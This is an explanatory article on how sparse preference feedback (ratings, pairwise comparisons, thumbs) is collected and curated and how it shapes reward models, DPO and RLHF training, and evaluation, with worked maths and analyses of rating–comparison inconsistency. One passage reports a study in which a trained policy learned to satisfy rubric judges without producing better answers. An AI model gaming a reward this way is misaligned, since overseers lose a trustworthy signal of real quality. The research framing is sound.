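# How the collection and curation of sparse preference feedback affects reward models, policy training and evaluation

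## What is sparse preference feedback, and where does it enter training?

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This makes it fluent but not helpful. Given a question, for example, it may respond with more questions. Developers therefore add a second phase, called post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers to sample instructions. The model then writes its own answers, people or programs judge them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Preference feedback is the part of this judging that relies on someone's view of which answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, and they collect it from people or from AI models that stand in for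 people.

Preference feedback usually contains little detail. An annotator (the person or AI model that gives the feedback) reads an answer of several hundred words and returns one number, or reads two answers and returns one choice. These labels have to convey everything the developer wants the model to learn about tone, accuracy, length and tact.

### Sparse and dense feedback

Sparse feedback is a single score for a whole answer or a single choice between whole answers, with no comment on their parts. Dense feedback also locates or explains faults, as in a written critique, a mark on the offending phrase, or a verdict on each step of a calculation. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) studies only sparse formats because dense feedback is difficult and expensive to collect.

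Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A is "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." Answer B is "Eggs are a wonderful source of protein! Boil yours for about five minutes and enjoy." Five minutes leaves the yolk runny. An annotator might label the two answers as follows.

| Format | What the annotator judges | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
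| Rating, 1 to 7 | Each answer on its own | A: 6, B: 3 |
| Pairwise comparison | Both answers together | A is better |
| Comparison with preference strength | Both answers together | A is much better |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Usually the one answer a user received | A: up, B: down |

An annotator giving dense feedback would underline "five minutes" or note that B opens with a remark nobody asked for. None of the four labels in the table shows whether B was marked down for the wrong cooking time or the chatty opening, so a model trained on them can learn this only from many other examples.

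The formats also record different information. "A is better" is the same label whether A is excellent or merely less bad than B, while ratings of 6 and 3 record a level for each answer and the distance between them. However, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, warns that annotators use rating scales inconsistently, for instance by crowding towards the middle. Bansal and colleagues also point out that it is hard to give a poem in Shakespearean style an absolute score, but fairly easy to pick the better of two. The thumbs-up is the coarsest format. If B had deserved a 5, both answers might have earned a thumbs-up, and the labels would not have shown which was better. Ratings and comparisons of the same answers can even disagree about which answer is better.

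The same survey reports that most large training pipelines rely mainly on two-way choices, and it gives some evidence that this is sensible. In a test on HelpSteer3, a public dataset with choices, scores and written comments on the same answers, the two-way choice alone carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' pooled preference. Scores and comments added only a little. However, the test favoured the comparison format because its target was itself a preference. The survey also notes that a developer who wants to find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning needs richer labels.

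### From prompts to labels

Training a model on preference feedback involves five steps: sampling answers to prompts, collecting feedback on them, training a reward model, optimising the policy and evaluating the result. Curation means choosing which prompts, answers, annotators and labels enter the dataset and how much weight they get. Some curation happens at each step.

In a small study, Bansal and colleagues gathered 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, write five answers to each. At this stage, before anyone judges the answers, a team chooses the prompts, the model that answers them and the number of answers per prompt. A team can also construct answer pairs deliberately, as Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did in *Nemotron-Cascade* for part of their 82,000 pairs. They rewrote a prompt so that it drifted slightly off topic and had a stronger model answer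 the altered version. They then paired that answer, as the worse of the two, with a weaker model's answer to the original prompt. The construction determines which answer is labelled worse, and the worse answer is written well enough that the pair is not trivially easy. Asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers did not work.

The second step is to collect the feedback. Five answers yield five ratings or ten distinct pairs to compare. Bansal and colleagues bought both kinds of feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo, paying 150 dollars for 24,600 ratings and 600 dollars for 46,500 comparisons (which they call rankings, as many papers do). Each rating cost roughly 0.6 cents and each comparison 1.3 cents. Comparisons cost about twice as much because the researchers showed the model every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, to guard against position bias. They recorded a tie when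 the choice changed with the order. At this step, a team decides the format, whether to allow ties, which pairs to show, who annotates them and how many labels to collect per item. It cannot easily revise these decisions afterwards without paying again.

### From labels to a reward model

Annotators cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so a reward model learns from their labels to give any answer a numerical score. Wang and colleagues built their reward model from a 72-billion-parameter language model with a single linear layer on top that outputs the score.

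For comparisons, the usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a score and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores. With $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of zero, the probability is 50%. At a margin of 2.2, $e^{-2.2}$ is about 0.11, and 1/1.11 gives about 90%, so about nine in ten annotators should prefer the first answer. Doubling the margin to 4.4 raises the probability only to about 99%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a Bradley-Terry score has no meaning by itself. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C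 to A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, treats the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

Training adjusts the scores until the observed choices become as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the chosen and $y^-$ for the rejected response, the loss to minimise is

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

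The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. At a margin of 2.2, the loss is 0.11 if the label agrees with the model and 2.31 if it contradicts the model. The gradient with respect to the margin is also nine times as large for the contradicting label, so one wrong label on an easy pair more than cancels the effect of one right label.

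The loss has no term for preference strength, so it treats "much better" and "slightly better" the same unless a team adds something to distinguish them. It also requires a chosen and a rejected response, which leaves no way to represent a tie. Bansal and colleagues removed ties on the ground that nothing can be learned from them, which is true of the loss as written. *RENEW* (2026), which applies preference learning to models of an environment's dynamics, instead codes a tie as 0.5, halfway between a loss and a win. With that label, the error is smallest when the two scores are equal, so the model can learn from ties, and dropping them is a curation choice made at the reward-model step. Wang and colleagues also dropped ties. They started with 40,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons scored from −3 to 3, discarded those scored 0, and kept 36,000.

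Ratings call for a different loss. Bansal and colleagues rescaled each rating to a number $a'$ between 0 and 1 (under the simplest rescaling a 6 out of 7 becomes 0.83) and trained the model to predict it:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma(r(x,y)) - a'\big)^2\big]$$

This is ordinary regression, where the loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and given ratings. Each answer enters the loss separately, so the score does have an absolute meaning here, but it also reflects any annotator's habit of rating high or low.

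### From a reward model to a policy

The policy is the language model that a team trains, or selects from, to produce high-scoring answers. The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the weights of the language model untouched. Best-of-n samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(n)}\}} r(x,y)$$

Bansal and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling because it is simple. But it requires $n$ generations for every answer, and it can only return answers the original model generated.

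Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is to raise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage.

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

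KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of distance. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable near the kind of answer it learned from. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

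The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 2.2, then at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy favours the better one by 9 to 1, which matches the 90% of annotators who preferred it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy is nearly certain to choose that answer, with odds of more than three billion to one, because dividing by 0.1 multiplies the margin, and any error in it, by ten.

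Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this solution to skip the reward model. Turn the equation round and the reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison both answers share the prompt, so that term cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

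$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both. The method needs pairs of responses, but in thumbs-up data each answer is rated separately. For such data, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* points to KTO, a related method that learns from "desirable" and "undesirable" labels on single answers.

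Some current recipes, such as that of Wang and colleagues, omit the penalty. They sampled a group of answers to each prompt, subtracted the group's mean score from each answer's score and divided by the standard deviation, so an answer's result depended only on how it compared with the rest of its group. Curation at this fourth step means choosing the training prompts, the value of $\beta$, if used, and the weight of preference rewards relative to other rewards.

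Evaluation, the last stage, also uses preference feedback. The common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two open models, includes a win rate over 3,713 prompts. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the scoring corrected for answer length. The evaluator chooses the judge, the reference model, the correction and the feedback format, which can be ratings or comparisons, as in training.

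### Beside checkable rewards and rubrics

Preference feedback no longer dominates reinforcement learning for language models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside two other sources of reward. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests. Rubric rewards come from an AI judge that marks an answer on each of several explicit criteria, and the marks are combined into one score. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks as a now-standard stage.

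In the recipe described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, preference feedback is one of several training signals and is used mostly for conversation. NVIDIA first trained the larger model, which has 120 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and human preferences together, sending each answer to the matching checker or reward model. It then trained several specialist teachers from that model, including one for alignment with human preferences, and had the final model learn from all of them. The alignment teacher accounted for 20% of the prompts in the first round, compared with 35% for agentic tasks and 25% for reasoning. In the second round, which aimed to improve chat quality and vision, its share was 30%, the largest of any teacher. These shares are only a rough gauge of influence, and they reflect one company's practice.

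Whole-answer judgement has also begun to merge with the other kinds of feedback. NVIDIA's recent reward models write out an analysis of two answers before scoring them, and the one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) returned both a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a comparison from 1 to 6. For the 2026 alignment teacher, NVIDIA replaced the overall score with the average of scores on separate rubrics. Whole-answer judgement is still useful alongside rubrics, because it can reveal when a policy has learned to satisfy the rubric without giving better answers. This happened in the experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training.

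### The collector's choices

A team that sets out to gather preference data has six decisions to make, most of them before the first label comes in.

- Which format to use: ratings, comparisons, comparisons with strength, or thumbs. A team may collect two at once, as the data behind *Nemotron 3 Nano* did.
- Whether to allow ties. A scale from 1 to 6 has no midpoint and forces a choice; a scale from −3 to 3 has one, and then somebody must decide what to do with the zeros.
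- Which answers to pair. All ten pairs from five answers cost ten judgements per prompt, and some of those pairs will be nearly identical in quality. The answers may come from one model or from several.
- Who judges. In the 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the pooled human choice 60.5% of the time and a further human annotator matched it 62.7% of the time, with half credit where only one side had called a tie. The machine was nearly as good a stand-in as another person, but neither figure is high.
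- How many labels to buy per item. The same researchers pooled three human votes for each comparison in that check. On a fixed budget, three votes per item means a third as many items.
- What to filter out, and when. Ties are one candidate, and whole classes of prompt are another: Wang and colleagues took all mathematics and competitive-programming prompts out of their preference stage to reduce interference between domains.

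## Do ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree?

Ratings can be checked against comparisons of the same answers, because any two ratings imply a preference. If answer A gets a 6 and answer B gets a 5, the ratings favour A. If both get a 5, they imply a tie. Bansal and colleagues found that for about 60% of pairs, the implied preference differed from the one annotators gave in a direct comparison, which they called feedback inconsistency. This held for both people and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The figure is correct under their definition, but most of it comes from pairs where one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The human half of the experiment also compared two different groups of people. For both reasons, the figure can't be taken at face value to mean that the choice of format changes more than half of the labels in a dataset.

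### How the check worked

GPT-3.5-Turbo rated and compared the answers in about 42,000 pairs from Alpaca-7B. The researchers also drew 500 pairs at random and hired workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge them. Four workers compared each pair, and four rated each of the 1,000 answers from 1 to 7. The researchers pooled three of the four labels for their analysis. The workers and the model had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness alongside their own judgement.

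The workers could record a tie by choosing "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick one of the two answers, so its ties in the comparison columns below mean only that its choice changed with the order of the answers.

The rows show what the ratings implied, the columns show the result of the direct comparison, and every figure is a percentage of all pairs. Some totals are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

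GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs:

| Ratings imply | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 27.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 57.4 |
| First answer | 9.7 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 21.6 |
| Second answer | 9.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 21.0 |
| Total | 47.1 | 26.5 | 26.4 | 100 |

Humans, 500 pairs:

| Ratings imply | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer | Total |
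|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| First answer | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Second answer | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 100 |

The formats agree in the cells on the diagonal, which add up to 42.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 40.6% for humans. The remaining 58.0% and 59.4% are the published inconsistency. (The paper's introduction has these two figures swapped.)

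### What the 60% consists of

Adding up the other cells separates two very different kinds of disagreement (computed here from the tables).

| Outcome | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Same label in both formats | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Only the last row contains contradictory preferences. The problem is milder when one format gives a tie and the other a winner. A team that drops ties would then train on the pair in one format and discard it in the other.

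Many of the ties come from the rating scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so two answers often got the same rating. Rounding probably produced some of the human ties. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers rounded the mean of three ratings to a whole number, so 5.67 and 6.33 would both become 6.

When ratings and comparisons each favored one answer, they favored the same one 62% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo (14.3 of 23.2 percentage points) and 66% of the time for humans (27.3 of 41.5). Both rates are only modestly above the roughly 50% expected from two unrelated sets of choices.

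Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, makes this correction for the whole table. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if the two formats were unrelated but kept their overall shares of ties and winners:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The published tables give the following values (computed here):

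$$\text{GPT-3.5-Turbo:}\quad p_e = 0.574 \times 0.471 + 0.216 \times 0.265 + 0.210 \times 0.264 = 0.383, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.420 - 0.383}{1 - 0.383} \approx 0.06$$

$$\text{Humans:}\quad p_e = 0.408 \times 0.309 + 0.291 \times 0.320 + 0.300 \times 0.371 = 0.330, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.406 - 0.330}{1 - 0.330} \approx 0.11$$

These values are very low. On these answers, the ratings gave little information about which answer would win the comparison. The two formats rarely favored opposite answers, partly because ties were so common.

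A low figure could also mean that annotators disagree about these answers in any format. On comparisons, one worker agreed with the pooled choice of three others 62.7% of the time. That number includes half credit for one-sided ties, and the 40.6% does not. With half credit, the human table gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% (computed here), almost the same as the 62.7%. Neither number is impressive, because unrelated labels with the human table's tie rates would already score about 56% under this rule. The change of format may still have reduced agreement, because the 63.1% compares two pooled labels, which contain less noise than the single worker's label behind the 62.7%.

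### Different people gave the two kinds of label

According to the paper's appendix, 13 workers gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons. The human inconsistency therefore combines the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues varied which three of the four labels they pooled, the result had a standard deviation of only 1.6%. But each variation still compared one group of workers with the other, so the test could not separate the two effects.

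Ratings are especially sensitive to this, because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators made expert aesthetic judgements in both formats. The most severe annotator gave a mean score of 2.30 and the most generous 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Their rankings also correlated more closely with the group consensus when they came from comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than from ratings (0.71 to 0.87). If a severe worker rates answer A and a generous one rates answer B, B may win only because its rater was more generous. The worked examples in the appendix of the 2023 study list different raters for the two answers in a pair, so these differences may well have affected its human data.

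The same objection does not apply to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which produced both the ratings and the comparisons, and these still disagreed on 58% of pairs. But its comparisons were very unstable. Reversing the order of the answers changed its choice in 47.1% of pairs, and random choices would have changed in 50%.

People are also inconsistent when they judge the same answers twice in the same format. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points, but it is well above the matching figure in the human table, where the ratings favoured the winner of the comparison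 only 40% of the time (27.3 of 69.1 percentage points, computed here). People's inconsistency with themselves therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though different raters and a coarse scale might explain much of the rest.

### Close answers and different criteria

Bansal and colleagues proposed two causes: the answers in inconsistent pairs were close in quality, and annotators applied different criteria in each format.

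Their evidence that the answers were close in quality is the gap between the two ratings. Among pairs that human annotators rated unequally, the average gap was 1.58 points when the comparison favored the higher-rated answer, 1.28 when it favored the lower-rated one and 1.29 when it was a tie. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gaps were 1.22, 1.12 and 1.12. This pattern fits the explanation, but the differences are small on a seven-point scale. The study's design is stronger evidence, since all the answers came from one small model and about 80% of them scored above 4.

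Later work on AI judges also suggests that they are less consistent when the options are close in quality. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages by their relevance to a search query, and their choices changed with the order in roughly 24% to 45% of pairs. This happened more often when the passages were closer in relevance, but the models rarely chose the worse passage in both orders. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) attributes both a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with humans to the size of the quality gap. It also argues that the comparisons that produce most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for ranking.

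The evidence that people use different criteria when they rate and when they compare is harder to interpret, because the paper is inconsistent. According to the abstract, people rate denser answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare. The body of the paper has the opposite claim, illustrated by an example in the appendix. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words around the word "peeling". One answer was short and broke some of the rules, and the other, denser answer was a rambling story about two people and an orange. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the story, one of them because the short answer was "kind of boring in comparison". The raters gave the short answer a 4 and the story a 2, and listed the rules that the story broke.

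A second example, in which the task was to explain what the video game series Age of Empires is using a long passage about it, follows the same pattern. All three workers who compared the answers preferred the more detailed one, but the raters gave it a 4 and the other answer a 5, and two raters objected that the detailed answer copied the passage. The abstract therefore seems to have the two formats reversed. Even the corrected claim has weak support as a general rule, because the researchers collected explanations for only 50 pairs and published six. Preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons also both averaged 49.5 words, so length, a rough stand-in for density, made no difference overall.

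Another experiment in the appendix kept the seven-point scale and changed only the presentation, so that annotators saw both answers at once and rated each. For 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different preference from the separate ratings. Since the scale was the same, the difference between a score and a choice cannot be the only source of inconsistency. The researchers concluded that annotators attend to different qualities when they can see the alternative. That may be right, but they did not report repeating the separate ratings, which would have shown how much of the 58% was noise.

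Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took pairs of answers on which an AI judge had already stated a preference and had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions not to change its factual content. Across four open models acting as judges, the rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons and about 9% in ratings. This suggests that AI judges, at least, give style more weight when they see the answers side by side.

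### A dataset in which the formats agree

The two formats agreed far more closely in an NVIDIA dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Each annotator read a prompt with two answers, rated both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and then compared them. The comparison scale ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0, to discourage neutral judgments. Annotators could opt out only by marking both answers as invalid. Three to five people labelled each task and explained their preferences in writing.

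The pooled preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The correlations computed here from the 2023 tables are much lower, at 0.20 for humans and 0.11 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a win for the first answer counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a win for the second as −1. The finer preference scale NVIDIA used accounts for some of the gap, and NVIDIA's answers may have varied more in quality. The collection procedure probably accounts for much of the rest.

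Ratings and comparisons are more likely to agree when an annotator gives both in one sitting. An annotator who has just rated two answers 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. The ratings were also partly comparative, since annotators could see both answers while rating. If an annotator misses a factual error, the mistake affects both labels in the same way. In the 2023 study, where different workers gave the two labels, such a mistake would usually have affected only one.

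Averaging removes some of the remaining noise. Individual preferences in the NVIDIA data had a weighted kappa of 0.489, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. If that is the reliability of one annotator, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 3 × 0.489 / (1 + 2 × 0.489), or about 0.74, for an average of three (computed here). But Bansal and colleagues also pooled three human labels, so averaging alone can't explain the contrast.

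The NVIDIA team also removed outliers. For each task they kept the three preferences closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of tasks where even these three were more than two points apart. Together, these steps raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. The researchers then removed pairs whose rounded average was 0, which made up 22% of the samples. This raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs for training and validating reward models. (The correlation of 0.90 still includes the zeros.)

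Discarding the labels that disagree is bound to raise agreement, so the final kappa does not show that annotators found the task easy. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The closest three are 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records that the second answer is better. That label does not show that two of the five annotators preferred the first.

The filtering affects another result. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a preferred answer, which Wang and colleagues took as support for their view that comparisons separate answers more finely than a five-point scale. That is plausible, but guessing could produce a similar figure. If annotators saw no difference and chose −1 or 1 at random, three of them would all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree, so the filter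 would always record a preference (computed here). The guidelines also told annotators to choose the shorter answer when everything else was equal, which would produce consistent preferences between answers they considered equally good.

Survey research suggests that some of the difference between formats is real. According to Wang and colleagues, Alwin and Krosnick found in 1985 that ratings and rankings captured people's overall preferences about equally well but reflected different aspects of them. McCarty and Shrum found in 2000 that forced rankings separated people's preferences more clearly than rating scales did.

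### Results with newer AI judges

In the 2023 study, replacing GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-4 reduced inconsistency only from 58% to 50%. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later replication. It used the same definition, in which a tie in one format and a winner in the other counts as a conflict, and it also recorded a tie when the verdict changed with the order of the answers. But its 10,800 pairs contained answers from many models, and it balanced the dataset so that every rating level was equally common.

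| Judge | Conflicts with 5-point ratings | Conflicts with 100-point ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.4% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 24.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had a conflict rate of 58% in the 2023 study and 24% here. The prompts, the rating scale and possibly the model version also changed, but the rate most likely fell because the answers here differed more in quality. The newer GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo. A version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning had a conflict rate of 58.8%, about twice that of the ordinary version, so the choice of judge can still matter a great deal. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

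Wang and colleagues attribute the conflicts mainly to coarse rating scales, which give the same score to answers of different quality. Their results only partly support this, since moving from a 5-point to a 100-point scale lowered the conflict rate by 2 to 5 percentage points and left most conflicts in place. The rate fell further when they also averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, reaching 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o.

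AI judges also tend to give most answers similar, generous scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judges' scores averaged between 7 and 8 even for rejected answers. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs.

When ratings give a tie and a comparison gives a winner, the comparison may be the one that is wrong. Tripathi and colleagues also built pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so a tie was the correct result. Ratings produced a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, but comparisons produced one in only 2% to 7%, even though the judges were allowed to choose a tie.

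A judge may pick a different winner from such a pair when asked again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each, in random order. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the judges still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict for that pair. About three in ten pairs got the same verdict every time, while for a similar share more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. The study is small and used deliberately close pairs. A study that collects one verdict per pair will count some of this instability as disagreement between ratings and comparisons.

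## What can a reward model learn from each feedback format?

Even if annotators were perfectly consistent, a reward model would learn different things from different formats, because any set of labels fits many sets of scores. Error-free comparisons determine the order of the answers to a prompt but not how far apart their scores are, so the two answers about boiled eggs would get the same label whether their true scores were 6 and 3, 6 and 5.9, or 600 and 3. The other formats narrow down the possible scores in different ways.

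| Format | What error-free labels fix | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The order of the answers to one prompt | The size of every gap and the level of every answer |
| Comparison with preference strength | The order, and a rough size for each gap | Gaps within one category, and all levels |
| Rating | A rough level for each answer, on a scale shared by all prompts | Differences too small to change the rating, and the true size of each step |
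| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether an answer clears one threshold | Everything else |

Only some of the missing information matters for training, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, work out which part does. They assume that a developer's preferences between language models obey four standard axioms of decision theory, which implies that the developer in effect adds up rewards over all prompts. Two reward functions then rank every possible model in the same order exactly when

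$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The shift $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, so the overall level of the scores on a prompt does not matter. For example, adding ten points to every answer to the egg question does not change which model is best. But the factor $a$ must be the same for all prompts, so the size of a gap on one prompt relative to a gap on another does matter. A reward model cannot learn these relative sizes from comparisons, because every label would stay the same if all the gaps on one prompt grew a thousandfold.

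### Why order is not always enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only from ordinal data (labels that record which response is better but not by how much) can always select the model the developer prefers. In their example, Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is far more valuable because Model B's improvements total only 0.4.

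Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. The first model gives the better answer to the first prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on which answers are better but care about the prompts differently. The first developer values the improvement at 100 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second, and so prefers the first model. The second developer reverses these values and prefers the second model. Both would label every comparison identically, so an algorithm would receive the same data from both and return the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

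Strength labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the two improvements are worth 100 and 5, both developers might label each one "much better", and the same proof applies. Any scale with a fixed number of levels has this weakness, although a finer scale reduces it.

The theorem assumes that an annotator always picks the better answer. Real annotators vary, and the Bradley-Terry model uses this variation to estimate how much better one answer is than another, with a larger margin the more often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that agreement is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would give both improvements the same large margin. They also point out that most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes it impossible to measure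 how often people would agree. This objection is weaker, because a reward model can pool thousands of similar pairs. But pooling would only give a better estimate of agreement, so the first objection would still apply.

### When the theorem matters

The theorem matters only when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse. Best-of-$n$ sampling has no such trade-off, because it picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt separately. A reward model that orders the sampled answers correctly will therefore always select the best one, whatever the size of its margins. Correct ordering would also be enough for a hypothetical policy that could learn the best answer to every prompt.

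Training with a KL penalty trades reward against staying close to the reference model. Suppose two prompts each have two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, and the better answer is worth 5 more on the first prompt and 0.2 more on the second. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy chooses the better answer 99.3% of the time on the first prompt but only 55% on the second, where the gain justifies only a small change (computed here from the formula for the optimal policy). If annotators were nearly unanimous on both prompts, a Bradley-Terry reward model would give both a large margin, and the policy would move almost as far for the small improvement as for the large one. A real model also uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning one answer can make another worse.

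Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by following 100 validation pairs through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. This result is suggestive at best, because some of those pairs may have been mislabelled, and a model that learns the right preference will have a higher loss on a mislabelled pair.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

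As a remedy, they propose cardinal feedback, which records the size of a preference in units that can be added up. They borrowed a method from experimental economics and asked annotators for their willingness to pay, the most they would happily spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. A 5-dollar improvement should then equal five 1-dollar improvements, which is not true of steps on a rating scale. Their second theorem shows that a reward model trained to predict these amounts will always lead to the preferred model if the amounts are accurate and cover every pair of answers to every prompt, and if each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator.

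The researchers collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and from an Anthropic dataset. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about common data structures was only "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error, and the annotator put the improvement at 6.34. In another pair, both answers explained "nuclear family" accurately, one a little more formally, and the annotator put the improvement at 0.13.

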